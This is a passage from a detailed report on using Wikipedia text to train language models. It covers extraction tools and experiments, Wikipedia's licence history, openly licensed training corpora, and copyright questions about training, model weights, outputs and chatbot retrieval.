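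Penedo warns that extraction may be poor for some languages because the HTML is not standardised between editions. For example, a rule that recognises a warning box in English may miss its equivalent in another edition and leave the warning's text in the article. He recommends that anyone who depends on such a language adapt the code, which Hugging Face has published. The card does not name the affected languages or give error rates, but Hugging Face offers a web page that shows FineWiki's version of an article beside the 2023 version and the live one, so a speaker of the language can check a sample.

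Smaller projects have taken the same approach. *Dataset Card for Enwiki Dataset* describes a regularly updated copy of about seven million English articles in Markdown, with templates expanded. One version splits the articles into pieces of about 700 words and labels each with the headings above it, which suits programs that answer questions by searching for passages.

### Structured Contents

Wikimedia Enterprise's Structured Contents format delivers each article as JSON instead of one long text. The abstract, sections, lists, images, infoboxes, tables and references are separate items. The format, still an experimental release in October 2026, covers nine languages: English, Spanish, Portuguese, French, German, Italian, Indonesian, Dutch and Welsh.

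The JSON of Baker's infobox includes her age at death, which is missing from the wikitext. For her death, the wikitext has a template containing only the dates of her death and birth as numbers, and the template calculates the age. In the JSON, the field "Died" reads "April 12, 1975 (aged 68) Paris, France". But the field "Born" runs her birth name, date and place together without separators, so a program still has to work out where the name ends.

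The JSON keeps the columns of tables. For Baker's films, it lists the headings (year, title, role, notes, reference) and then each row's cells in the same order. Each table also has a confidence score, 0.8 in this case. Wikimedia Enterprise cautions that a section may refer to a table that is missing from the output, and that some tables in the output belong to no section, so a developer can't always put the tables back in their places.

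In April 2025 Wikimedia Enterprise released files in this format on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning datasets and competitions. They covered English and French and left out references and other elements that were not prose, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* (2025). An update in May 2026 added references, tables, images and lists. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, the new files hold 10,468,881 articles, 7.6 million of them English, in about 48 GB of Parquet, a compact table format that common data tools open directly. Each record identifies the revision and includes automatic scores, one of which estimates the risk that editors will undo the latest edit. A corpus builder could use that score to leave out doubtful revisions.

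Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells fresher and larger supplies of this data, argues that most of the value of Wikipedia's knowledge disappears when developers flatten articles into text, but it gives no measurement to support "most". It lists categories among the losses and presents its dataset as keeping everything on that list, but according to its own description, the format does not include categories. Anyone who needs them, as Škorić and Palma did to compare articles on the same subject, has to fetch them separately and match the records by identifier.

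| | wikimedia/wikipedia (2023) | FineWiki (2025) | Structured Contents files (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | All editions | 325 | English and French |
| Templates in sentences | Deleted | Expanded | Expanded |
| Tables | Deleted | In the text, as Markdown | Separate data |
| Infoboxes | Deleted | Separate data | Separate data |
| References | Deleted | Deleted | Separate data |

### Whether better extraction makes better models

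A model should learn more from more complete text. The relevant experiments used general web pages, where the extractor mainly has to separate an article from menus and advertisements.

At the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025, *AICC*) extracted the text of two 2023 Common Crawl snapshots in two ways. One version came from Trafilatura, a widely used program that follows hand-written rules. The other came from a small language model they trained to label each block of a page as main content or not. This model cannot invent text because it only selects from existing blocks. The team filtered and deduplicated both versions identically, then trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on 62 billion tokens from each.

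The model trained on the new extraction averaged 50.82% across 13 standard tests, compared with 49.74% for the Trafilatura model. General knowledge improved most, by 1.93 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for reasoning and 0.35 for reading comprehension.

A gain of this size is close to what chance can produce. The average score of the model trained on the new extraction fell from 50.43% to 49.61% between two neighbouring checkpoints and rose again at the next. That model led at fourteen of the fifteen checkpoints where both models were tested, by 0.06 to 1.87 points. This suggests a real effect, but all fifteen comparisons come from one pair of training runs. Liu and colleagues report the same scores to the second decimal place, but several people worked on both papers, so this is not independent confirmation.

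Identical filters also do not fully isolate the effect of extraction, because they act on the extracted text, and a page may pass with one extraction program and fail with another. After filtering, Ma and colleagues had 372 billion tokens from the new extraction and 317 billion from Trafilatura. The two models' training data therefore differed in which pages it included as well as in how complete those pages were.

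In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three rule-based programs (resiliparse, Trafilatura and jusText) on the same Common Crawl pages and applied the same filters to each result. Of the pages that passed the filters under at least one program, only 39% passed under more than one. They also trained 1-billion-parameter models on 29 billion tokens and 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens, and evaluated them on a standard set of language tests.

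| Program | What it does with tables | General tests, 1B model | General tests, 7B model | Table questions, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resiliparse | Separates columns with spaces | 28.5 | 42.6 | 11.9 |
| Trafilatura | Writes Markdown, sometimes loses cells | 29.6 | 41.9 | 3.7 |
| jusText | Usually deletes them | 29.3 | 41.2 | 1.6 |

No program consistently scored best on the general tests. When the team repeated the 1-billion-parameter run three times, resiliparse averaged 28.3 and Trafilatura 28.6, with standard deviations of 0.7 and 1.0, so the gap was well within the variation between runs. Ma and colleagues used different tests, so their 1.08 points can't be compared directly with these figures, but this variation is a reason to want repeated runs before relying on their result.

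The last column comes from a separate experiment, and its differences are too large to dismiss in this way. Li and colleagues selected web pages with genuine data tables, extracted them with each program, and mixed the results into the training text at 20%. They then tested the models on WikiTableQuestions, which is built on tables from Wikipedia. With resiliparse, the model scored 11.9%, more than three times its score with Trafilatura. A model trained on twice as many tokens but without such pages in its mixture scored 1.1%.

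It is less clear why resiliparse did best. Its plain columns beat Trafilatura's Markdown even on questions that presented the table in Markdown, but Trafilatura had also dropped the contents of some cells, and the team could not separate the effect of the format from that of the missing contents. The result therefore doesn't settle whether Markdown is a good choice for FineWiki's tables.

A larger test gave a similar result. Li and colleagues took an existing model of 7 billion parameters, redid the last stage of its pretraining on a mixture that included the table pages, and averaged the parameters of the old and new versions. Its score on the table questions rose from 5.0% to 22.4%, while its general score fell from 56.0 to 55.7. Meta's Llama 3, which is similar in size but was trained on more than five times as many tokens, scored 29.3% on the table questions.

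For pages with computer code, the choice of extraction program mattered less. In one set-up, adding pages extracted by resiliparse raised the average score on a programming test from 22.5% to 25.0%. Adding jusText's versions lowered it to 21.4%, probably because jusText often removes the code and keeps the surrounding text. When the team trained models from scratch, none of the three versions improved on leaving the pages out.

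No published experiment appears to have tested this on Wikipedia alone. A simple test would be to train the same small model several times on the same articles, using text converted from wikitext for half the runs and text from rendered pages for the other half, and compare the scores. Results from general web pages do not settle the question, because extractors there often lose whole paragraphs or keep advertisements, while a wikitext converter mostly loses numbers, tables and short phrases.

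Better extraction of Wikipedia may have only a small effect in a full-sized training set, because Wikipedia supplies a small share of the tokens and Common Crawl contains rendered copies of many of the same articles. A height missing from the dump may still reach the model through the crawl. Based on the tables experiment, any gain would probably appear in questions about tables and quantities, and an average over general tests could easily hide it.

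## How wikis came to carry open licences, and which ones enter training sets

Copyright law gives authors the exclusive right to copy and adapt their texts, so a developer needs permission or a legal exception to put an article in a training set. Wikipedia's editors give permission in advance, through a licence that sets conditions for reuse. Their first licence was poorly suited to an encyclopedia, and replacing it required a new version of that licence and a vote, and relied on disputed points of law.

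### A licence for software manuals

Wikipedia grew out of Nupedia, an online encyclopedia that Wales opened in March 2000. Sanger ran it, and groups of reviewers checked the articles. Nupedia first used its own licence, but Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement and headed the Free Software Foundation, pressed Wales to adopt the GNU Free Documentation License (GFDL) instead.

Wales (2000), in the mailing-list message *Free documentation licenses*, explained why he was considering the GFDL for Nupedia. He wrote that many people suspected open-content projects of trading on the prestige of open-source software without being truly open, and that a GNU licence would reassure them. He also noted that the GFDL lets an author mark certain passages as unalterable, which could guarantee Nupedia the credit it wanted. Nupedia switched to the GFDL in January 2001, the month Wikipedia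 started, according to Wikipedia's article on Nupedia. The Free Software Foundation had just begun its own encyclopedia, GNUpedia, and merged it into Nupedia after the switch, according to the GNU Project's *The Free Encyclopedia Project*. Wikipedia also used the GFDL.

The GFDL lets anyone copy, change and sell a text, but every changed version must carry the same licence. The GNU Project designed it for manuals to accompany free programs and recommended it for any work of instruction or reference, so an encyclopedia seemed to qualify. But several of the conditions assume a book with a publisher. For example, anyone who prints more than 100 copies may have to put specified phrases on the front and back covers, and anyone who distributes more than 100 copies in a format that is hard to edit must also provide an editable version.

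For short texts, the GFDL's most awkward condition was that every copy had to include the whole licence. The licence took up about five printed pages, according to *GFDL 1.3 released, will allow Wikimedia migration to Creative Commons license* (2008) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-written newspaper. A teacher handing out a one-page article had to attach all five to each copy. The Signpost's *License changes* (2007) reported that a draft second version of the GFDL would remove this requirement for excerpts of up to 20,000 characters, or twelve printed pages. The Free Software Foundation was still collecting comments on that draft when it released a smaller update in November 2008.

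The GFDL also kept Wikipedia from exchanging text with many newer wikis, such as Wikitravel and Citizendium. These used CC BY-SA, one of a family of simpler licences written by Creative Commons, an American non-profit launched in 2002. Under CC BY-SA, a link can replace the full licence text, but like the GFDL it requires credit to the authors and the same licence on adaptations. An editor therefore could not lawfully copy a paragraph from Wikitravel to Wikipedia, or back.

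### The 2009 change of licence

Normally only the copyright holder can put a text under a different licence, and Wikipedia had too many copyright holders to ask. But its copyright notice offered the text under version 1.2 of the GFDL "or any later version", and the Free Software Foundation writes the later versions. If it published one that allowed a switch to CC BY-SA, the new permission would also cover existing contributions.

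The Wikimedia Foundation asked for such a version in late 2007. Lee (2008), in *FSF Releases New Version of GNU Free Documentation License*, announced the result, GFDL 1.3, on 3 November 2008 and offered the same terms to every public wiki. The new permission is in section 11. As the Free Software Foundation's *GFDL v1.3 FAQ* explains it, a wiki could move a text to CC BY-SA 3.0 on four conditions:

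- The text was available under GFDL 1.3, which took in everything that authors had offered under version 1.2 "or any later version".
- It had no cover texts or unalterable sections.
- If it first appeared somewhere other than a public wiki, someone had added it to a wiki before 1 November 2008.
- The wiki made the move by 1 August 2009.

The November date had already passed when the Free Software Foundation announced it, so nobody could paste a GFDL manual into a wiki just to republish it under CC BY-SA. The foundation did not want to create a general right to switch licences, so it set the August date to make each wiki choose one and keep to it.

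Erik Moeller, the Wikimedia Foundation's deputy director, said that either all of its GFDL wikis would change licence or none would, so that editors could keep moving text between them. Contributors voted from 12 April to 3 May 2009. Volunteers managed the vote on the servers of SPI, an independent non-profit, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia community votes 75% in favor of CC BY-SA* (2009). Of the more than 17,000 editors who took part, 75% were in favour, 10% were against and 15% had no opinion, so support was about 88% among those who took a side. The English Wikipedia changed its copyright notice in June, and on 30 June Moeller reported in *Licensing update rolled out in all Wikimedia wikis* (2009) that the rest had followed.

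In *Wikimedia Licensing Policy Change* (2009), Hietanen, a lawyer whose doctoral thesis was on Creative Commons licensing, doubted that the relicensing was legally sound. Hietanen pointed out that the result of the vote also applied to text by tens of thousands of contributors who had not voted. If a writer had published a book under GFDL 1.2 in 2003, and a reader had turned one chapter into a Wikipedia article in 2005, the chapter's licence would have changed twice by 2009, possibly without the writer's knowledge. According to Hietanen, most European countries have laws that nullify an author's agreement to kinds of use that did not exist when the author signed it. Section 11 also did not specify which version of CC BY-SA it meant, although Creative Commons then had ten slightly different English-language versions for different countries.

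These objections are strongest for text that came from outside Wikipedia, like the chapter in Hietanen's example. An editor who typed directly into Wikipedia had at least seen a notice that mentioned later versions, and under the GFDL those versions had to be "similar in spirit". Hietanen conceded that, some months after the change, no contributor had objected strongly enough to complain. Reusers have relied on the change ever since.

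Wikimedia kept the GFDL alongside CC BY-SA. Contributors license their own writing under both, and the Terms of Use allow reusers to follow either one. Editors may also import other people's text that is available only under CC BY-SA, but they can no longer import text available only under the GFDL. A single CC BY-SA-only import means the whole article cannot be reused under the GFDL. Anyone who copies millions of articles cannot easily tell which ones contain such imports, so CC BY-SA is the practical choice.

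### Version 4.0

In June 2023 the Wikimedia Foundation moved from CC BY-SA 3.0 to 4.0, which Creative Commons had published ten years earlier. The Signpost's *WMF Terms of Use now in force, new Creative Commons licensing* (2023) reported that the change came with new Terms of Use, which took effect on 7 June after a consultation from February to April.

The Wikimedia Foundation's *Stepping into the future* (2023) gives the reasons for moving from version 3.0 of the licence to version 4.0. Under 3.0, editors could not copy in text that United Nations bodies and national governments had published under 4.0. Version 4.0 is also a single worldwide text with official translations, whereas 3.0 had separate national versions. Under 4.0, people who reuse text in bulk can credit the authors by linking to a page that lists them, and they have some time to correct a wrong credit.

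Edits made before the change stay under version 3.0, according to Creative Commons' *Wikipedia Moves to CC 4.0 Licenses* (2023), and that version allows people to combine them with 4.0 material in an adaptation. An article that nobody has edited since the change is therefore still under 3.0, and a newer revision of an old article mixes wording from both periods. The time stamp in each dump record shows whether the article has been edited since the change. For most purposes the difference is small, because both versions require credit and share-alike.

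### Who can grant a different licence

Wikipedia's contributors keep the copyright in what they write. The Wikimedia Foundation states that it does not own most of the site's text and that reusers who follow the licence need no specific permission from it. Under Wikipedia's copyright policy, reusers need to ask the Foundation only about its trademarked logos.

A company can negotiate with a newspaper's publisher to train on its archive without the usual restrictions, but no single party can waive Wikipedia's share-alike terms. The company would need the agreement of every author whose wording survives in each article, and many of them are known only by a username. Some editors also release their contributions under other licences or into the public domain, as Wikipedia allows, but this frees only their own wording, not the earlier text they built on. The Wikimedia Foundation can charge for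 faster or tidier delivery of the data, as it does through Wikimedia Enterprise, but it cannot sell an exemption from the licence.

Under the Wikimedia Foundation's Terms of Use, contributors agree not to revoke the licence they have granted, even if they stop using the site. An editor who objects to AI training therefore cannot withdraw old contributions from the dumps, although the licence conditions still apply to anyone who uses the text.

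The route Wikimedia took in 2009 closed on 1 August that year. Anyone adapting a CC BY-SA text can still use a later version of the licence, and Creative Commons decides what later versions contain. Creative Commons' *Wikipedia licensing Q&A posted* (2008) quotes an open letter in which Stallman acknowledged that a wiki that switched would be trusting Creative Commons, instead of the Free Software Foundation, with future changes to its licence. He thought that trust was justified.

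### Wikis beyond Wikipedia

The licence can differ between wikis, and sometimes between parts of one wiki. The Wikimedia Foundation's *License information*, a guide for people who download its dumps, gives the GFDL and CC BY-SA 4.0 as the general rule for original text. This includes talk pages, which can be reused on the same terms as articles. Wikisource is a partial exception, since most of its text comes from books whose copyright has expired, and the licence can apply only to what editors have added.

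Wikinews articles published since 25 September 2005 are under CC BY 2.5, which has no share-alike condition, and earlier ones are in the public domain. Wikidata's facts are under CC0, a Creative Commons document by which authors give up all their rights, but its discussion pages are under CC BY-SA.

These sister projects are small beside Wikipedia. The page counts that Škorić and Palma give for their seven South Slavic languages, before cleaning, add up as follows:

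| Project | Contents | Languages that have it | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | 7 | 2,168,396 |
| Wikisource | Transcribed books and documents | 6 | 88,371 |
| Wikinews | News reports | 3 | 53,938 |
| Wikiquote | Quotations | 5 | 20,721 |
| Wikibooks | Textbooks | 6 | 3,974 |

The four smaller projects supply about 7% of the pages, and most of those are Serbian. Serbian Wikinews alone has 53,141 pages, while the Bosnian and Bulgarian editions have fewer than 900 between them. A developer who adds the sister projects to a multilingual corpus therefore helps some languages much more than others.

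Many wikis outside the Wikimedia Foundation have open licences because they followed Wikipedia's example. Wikia (now Fandom), a company Wales co-founded, hosts the largest group, with thousands of wikis on games, television series and similar subjects. Most of them used the same GFDL clause as Wikipedia and moved to CC BY-SA on 19 June 2009, as Creative Commons reported. CC BY-SA lets anyone reuse the text, including commercially, even though a company hosts the wikis and earns money from them.

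For wikis that Wikimedia does not run, Kandpal and colleagues used unofficial dumps made by WikiTeam, a volunteer group. These dumps cover a great variety of subjects, but each shows the wiki and its licence notice as they stood on the day a volunteer saved them. A developer also has to check the terms wiki by wiki instead of once for all of Wikimedia.

### What openly licensed collections accept

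Most developers of large models do not select text by licence. A few teams do, and their rules differ mainly in how they treat CC BY-SA.

For the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues accept any licence that meets the Open Knowledge Foundation's Open Definition 2.1, under which anyone may use, change and share the material for any purpose. CC BY, CC BY-SA and the common open-source software licences qualify, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations don't. They acknowledge that someone who chose an open licence may never have thought of language models, but note that such licences usually cover media and formats not yet invented.

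Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) apply a similar standard in *Common Corpus*, a collection of about two trillion tokens from a project led by the French company PleIAs. Most of the text is in the public domain, including old books and newspapers from national libraries. They took scientific papers only if the catalogue listed them as CC BY, CC BY-SA or public domain.

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) is much stricter. It accepts sources that never had copyright, such as works of the US federal government, and sources that have since entered the public domain. It accepts a source still under copyright only if the licence leaves users largely unencumbered. CC0 always meets this last test, CC BY meets it when a developer can credit one body for everything, such as the European Union, and CC BY-SA never meets it.

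Wikipedia therefore fails because Bommarito and colleagues consider it impracticable to credit the particular articles behind a model's answer, and because they believe share-alike would force developers to release the model itself under CC BY-SA. That claim about share-alike is disputed, and they acknowledge that the legal question is open, but they left Wikipedia out because of the risk to people who use the data later.

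| | Common Pile | Common Corpus | KL3M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.6 TB | 7.4 TB | 3 TB |
| Languages | Mostly English | Many | Mostly English |
| CC BY | Accepted | Accepted | Sometimes accepted |
| CC BY-SA, including Wikipedia | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |
| Main contents | 30 varied sources | Public-domain books, newspapers and official documents, open science, code | Government and legal documents |

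Rejecting CC BY-SA leaves KL3M with mostly official documents. Of the 15 datasets in its legal summary, 12 hold American government publications, patents or court records. The others hold company filings with the US financial regulator, the European Union's official journal and British legislation. For legal definitions, Bommarito and colleagues use the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary* because recent editions are still under copyright. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, also uses CC BY-SA, so the rule excludes its many informal explanations as well as the encyclopedias.

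Even strict licence tests involve judgement. Bommarito and colleagues warn that Britain's Open Government Licence restricts computational analysis in ways that would complicate training, yet they accept British legislation under that licence and describe the licence as compatible with CC BY.

### Wrong labels and licences for whole collections

These rules work only if the licence on a document is genuine. Kandpal and colleagues use the term "license laundering" for cases in which someone, usually not the rights holder, redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence it never had. A wiki contributor can do this carelessly by pasting a newspaper report into an article, where the page displays CC BY-SA although the newspaper never granted that licence. The same problem can arise on fan wikis when contributors copy dialogue from a film or descriptions from a game.

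Wikipedia's volunteers look for and delete such copying, but the Wikimedia Foundation warns that its dumps may contain cases they haven't found yet, and that people use the dumps at their own risk. Some quotations are lawful on Wikipedia only because of fair use, an exception in American copyright law that depends on context, so they may not be lawful elsewhere.

To limit laundering, Kandpal and colleagues kept only sources where they were confident that the rights holder had supplied the licence. They excluded a dataset of YouTube transcripts and the scientific catalogue OpenAlex, whose licence information they consider unreliable. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices. The search also found pages that only credited an openly licensed photograph, so they checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand and kept only those where a Creative Commons licence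 covered everything. They do not claim to have caught every case of laundering.

Langlais and colleagues used OpenAlex's licence field to choose papers. Bommarito and colleagues criticised Common Corpus for lacking a real explanation of how copyright was verified, and reported finding a good deal of restricted material in it, but gave no examples. Two months later, Langlais and colleagues described checks for old books and newspapers based on the author's lifespan and the date of the work. The dispute over OpenAlex remains, and concerns the scientific papers more than the wiki text.

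A second source of confusion is the licence on a collection as a whole. Large web corpora such as FineWeb and Dolma carry ODC-By, a database licence that requires only credit. It covers the selection and arrangement of the documents and leaves the copyright in each document with its author. Because these corpora draw on Common Crawl, a developer who downloads one can receive Wikipedia articles that are still under CC BY-SA, along with news stories whose publishers have given no permission.

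## What the licence asks of someone who trains a model

A developer who trains a model on Wikipedia's text may have to meet both conditions of its CC BY-SA licence, credit and share-alike, or only one, or neither. This depends on what the developer does with the text and whether copyright law already allows that use.

### When the conditions apply

A Creative Commons licence is a permission from the copyright holder, so its conditions bind only people who need that permission. Under section 2(a)(2) of CC BY-SA 4.0, users do not have to follow the licence where an exception to copyright covers their use. According to *Mapping the Impact of Share Alike/Copyleft Licensing on Machine Learning* (Szkalej and Senftleben, 2024), a University of Amsterdam study of European law, licences of this kind leave exceptions intact to avoid taking away freedoms people already have.

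The main American exception to copyright is fair use. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. A use with a new purpose, which judges call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

A 2019 European Union directive created copyright exceptions for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns in text or data. Article 3 is for research organisations, libraries, museums and archives, and copyright holders cannot opt out of it. Article 4 is open to everyone, including companies, unless the copyright holder has expressly reserved the right. Both require lawful access to the text, and a web page that anyone can open generally meets this requirement.

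According to Creative Commons' primer on AI training, credit and share-alike are due only when someone shares the work, or an adaptation of it, with the public. A developer therefore owes them only for an act that needs permission and also shares the text with the public.

| Act | What credit would mean | What share-alike would mean | Does the duty arise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying articles to train | Nothing while the copies stay private | Nothing while the copies stay private | No |
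| Publishing a cleaned dataset | A link to each article, the licence, and a note of changes | The article text stays under CC BY-SA | Almost always |
| Publishing model weights | A link to the training dataset | The model goes under CC BY-SA | Only if the weights contain protected wording, which is disputed |
| Producing text that repeats or closely follows an article | Credit and a link beside the text | The text goes under CC BY-SA | Yes, if it takes protected wording and no exception covers it |

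### Copying articles to train

Training involves several copies: the downloaded dump, the converted text, and the pieces that the training program loads. Each could infringe copyright without permission or an exception. CC BY-SA permits copying, including for commercial purposes, and its conditions apply only when the material is shared. A company that keeps its copies to itself therefore has no obligations to Wikipedia's editors at this stage, even in a country with no exception for training.

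Unlike Wikipedia's text, a newspaper's archive comes with no general permission to copy, so a developer who copies it must rely on an exception to copyright. Wikipedia's licence also has no non-commercial clause. Creative Commons explains that such a clause applies to every use that needs permission, including private copying, so it could stop a company before training began.

*The Use of Wikipedia, Wikimedia, and Open Access Content for Artificial Intelligence* (Luth, 2024) describes three ways a developer in the EU can lawfully train on wiki text: under the research exception, under the general exception if nobody has opted out, or under the licence itself. A developer who can't use either exception can still rely on the licence.

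### Publishing a cleaned dataset

Someone who puts a cleaned copy of Wikipedia online is sharing the articles, so the licence applies in the ordinary way. Szkalej and Senftleben conclude that publicly offering such a dataset in the EU probably requires the copyright holders' permission, because the mining exceptions cover copying for analysis but not distributing the result.

Cleaned wiki text may be adapted material, which the publisher must license under CC BY-SA or an equivalent. Or the cleaning may be only a technical modification, which the licence allows without treating the result as an adaptation. Stripping out markup looks technical, while numbering the headings and dropping whole sections, as Škorić and Palma did, looks more like adaptation. The choice matters little, because the original licence stays on the articles either way. Share-alike does not spread to unrelated documents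 in the same collection, since a novel stored beside an encyclopedia article is not derived from it.

Giving credit mostly means keeping the right information in each record, such as the article's web address, which leads to the page history listing its editors. The publisher must also identify the licence and say that the text has changed. Luth notes that The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection that includes Wikipedia, lists only web addresses as its sources, and doubts whether these satisfy the attribution requirement.

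Szkalej and Senftleben raise a further risk for companies that download such datasets. If the publisher drops the share-alike terms, a court might decide that the company has no lawful access to the articles, and the company could then lose the mining exceptions. This risk seems modest for Wikipedia. Under CC BY-SA, the original authors automatically offer the licence to everyone who receives the text, however the publisher has labelled the file. The company could also download the same articles from the Wikimedia Foundation.

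### Publishing the weights

Developers can release a model by publishing its parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run it. The Creative Commons primer's rule for cautious developers is to release any model based on share-alike text under the same licence. Creative Commons warns that developers who follow this rule will probably do more than the law requires. The same strict reading of the licence led Bommarito and colleagues to leave Wikipedia out of the KL3M collection.

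Szkalej and Senftleben think the share-alike rule rarely binds. CC BY-SA defines adapted material as something based on the licensed text and modified in a way that needs the copyright holder's permission. They regard a trained model as a giant collection of data points and vectors, in which Wikipedia's editors have no copyright to support a share-alike claim unless protected wording survives.

A model can memorise passages and repeat them almost exactly, and it is most likely to memorise those that appear many times in its training text. Creative Commons says the only way to detect this at present is to find outputs very similar to the original, so nobody can say how much of Wikipedia a given model has stored.

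European courts have differed on whether a trained model contains copies of its training data. In November 2025 the High Court in London held, in Getty Images' case against the image-generator company Stability AI, that a model which does not store copies of its training images is not itself an infringing copy. A week later a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, against OpenAI, holding that song lyrics a model had memorised were present in its weights as copies and that the mining exception did not excuse them. Both were first-instance rulings, based on different evidence about memorisation. If other courts follow Munich, a published model that can recite Wikipedia articles would contain text under CC BY-SA. It would still be unclear whether the whole model would need the same licence, or only the memorised passages.

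A company that keeps its weights on its own servers does not share them, so neither condition applies at this point. Under the strict reading, the conditions would therefore apply to developers who publish their models, but not to those who only sell access through a chatbot.

Crediting the sources of a whole model is easier than meeting the share-alike condition, but such credit is not very informative. According to the Creative Commons primer, a link to the source of the training dataset is acceptable. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, although Luth considers it unclear whether this would satisfy the licence.

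### Text that repeats or follows an article

Copyright protects the wording of an article and its editors' creative choices, but not the facts. The licence doesn't require credit when a chatbot gives a lighthouse's height, even if the model learned the number from Wikipedia alone. It does require credit when the chatbot reproduces three paragraphs in the article's own words or translates the whole article, because a translation is an adaptation even though every word has changed.

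For cases in between, Szkalej and Senftleben ask whether protected features of the original are still discernible in the new text. They also argue that the EU's text and data mining exceptions don't protect this output, because they cover the analysis during training and not what the finished model writes. In the United States, fair use could still excuse a short quotation.

Share-alike raises an extra problem because a chatbot's operator may have no rights in an answer to license. ERCIM News, the magazine of a European research consortium, explains that text generated without enough human input has no copyright, so nobody can put it under a Creative Commons licence. Szkalej and Senftleben reply that an adaptation need not have its own copyright. They rely on a 2014 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice required a parody to be noticeably different from the existing work but not otherwise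 original. On their reading, the editors' licence still applies to any protected wording that remains.

The user of a model may be the one who breaks the licence. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medieval king and pastes the answer into a blog cannot tell that two paragraphs come almost unchanged from Wikipedia. Szkalej and Senftleben treat who is liable as a separate question from whether the text infringes.

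Share-alike applies more clearly to Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. Masnick and Moody (2026), on the technology site Techdirt, describe it as a copy of Wikipedia with text added by the Grok model. Share-alike was written to cover republished adaptations, whether a person or a program makes them. At launch, some pages carried a notice that the content came from Wikipedia under CC BY-SA 4.0.

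### What American judges have decided

Three American court rulings in 2025 shaped the debate on training. In February, Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected a fair-use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used editorial summaries from the legal database Westlaw to build a competing search tool that did not generate text. An appeal was pending in September 2026.

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco, William Alsup and Vince Chhabria, ruled on language models trained on books. Lee (2025), a law professor, agreed with both that such training has a highly transformative purpose. The judges differed on other points. In a case against Anthropic, Alsup held that the training was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not. In a case against Meta, Chhabria ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence of harm. But he suggested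 that a fair-use defence could often fail if competing machine-written works flood the market, a theory lawyers call market dilution.

Alsup's objection hardly applies to Wikipedia, since the Wikimedia Foundation gives away its dumps. The market dilution argument fits better, because a chatbot answers many questions that people used to look up in an encyclopedia. But judges usually look for lost sales or licence fees, and Wikipedia charges readers nothing. It could lose readers, and with them future editors and donors, though it is uncertain whether a court would count that as market harm.

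Beutler Ink's *Hail to the new chief (executive)* reports a separate ruling on model outputs, in which a New York judge refused to dismiss the Authors Guild's claim that ChatGPT's answers can infringe novelists' copyright. The ruling does not settle the claim, which was partly about summaries of novels, but it suggests that a text can infringe copyright without repeating its source's wording. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, saw the ruling as a threat to Wikipedia, which has thousands of plot summaries. The same reasoning could in principle strengthen editors' claims against chatbots that paraphrase their articles. It would help editors less than novelists, because novelists invent their plots, while encyclopedia articles report facts that anyone may restate.

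### The Wikimedia Foundation's brief

The New York case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and The New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein. In September 2026 both sides asked Stein to decide the main questions without a trial. More than 50 outside parties then filed written arguments, called amicus briefs. Albanese (2026), in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, counted 26 for the plaintiffs, 18 for the defendants and eight neutral.

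One of the neutral briefs came from the Wikimedia Foundation. As Rijo (2026) reports in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use*, the Foundation requested permission to file it on 29 October and made it public the next day. Its lawyers take three positions:

- Training a language model on copyrighted text is probably fair use.
- Fetching web pages and reproducing them in a chatbot's answers is probably not.
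- Copying a page from a website, taken by itself, should not count as a "use" under copyright law at all.

The first position favours OpenAI and the second favours the publishers. The third weakens the publishers' attempt to hold OpenAI liable for collecting the pages.

The second position concerns retrieval-augmented generation, in which a chatbot searches the web, copies passages into the prompt next to the user's question, and writes an answer from them. The model's weights do not change, and the program has access to the source page when it answers. The Foundation wants chatbots that do this to follow the source's licence, which for Wikipedia means credit and share-alike.

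The Foundation needs a ruling against fair use for this to work. If Stein decided that retrieval is fair use, OpenAI would owe editors no credit, because CC BY-SA's conditions don't apply to fair use. If Stein decided that retrieval requires permission, the newspapers could demand payment or refuse, and OpenAI would have to meet the two conditions on which Wikipedia's editors have already given permission.

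PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes OpenAI's motion, which defends ChatGPT's browsing function. The defence relies partly on an implied licence and refers to robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers may visit. This argument would fit Wikipedia awkwardly, because its permission is explicit and conditional. It is also a reason to discount the Foundation's claim that neither party had explored retrieval deeply.

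In its public statement on the brief, quoted in The A.V. Club's *Wikipedia chooses the middle ground in New York Times and OpenAI lawsuit* (2026), the Foundation warned that too narrow a version of fair use could hold back tools that help projects like Wikipedia. It also warned that unlimited fair use could lead publishers to close off their sites, which would leave Wikipedia's editors with fewer sources to cite under the verifiability rule.

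On 6 November 2026 Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, including the Foundation's. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) lists the Foundation's brief among those that support neither party. Approval means only that the judge may consider the arguments. Stein had not ruled on fair use by 11 November.

Share-alike would be hard to apply even if the Foundation won. If a chatbot blends a paragraph from Wikipedia with one from a newspaper, and the result adapts both, the chatbot's operator could not release it under CC BY-SA without the newspaper's agreement. Quoting the two separately, each with its own credit and link, would avoid the conflict.

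### The dispute over credit and giving back

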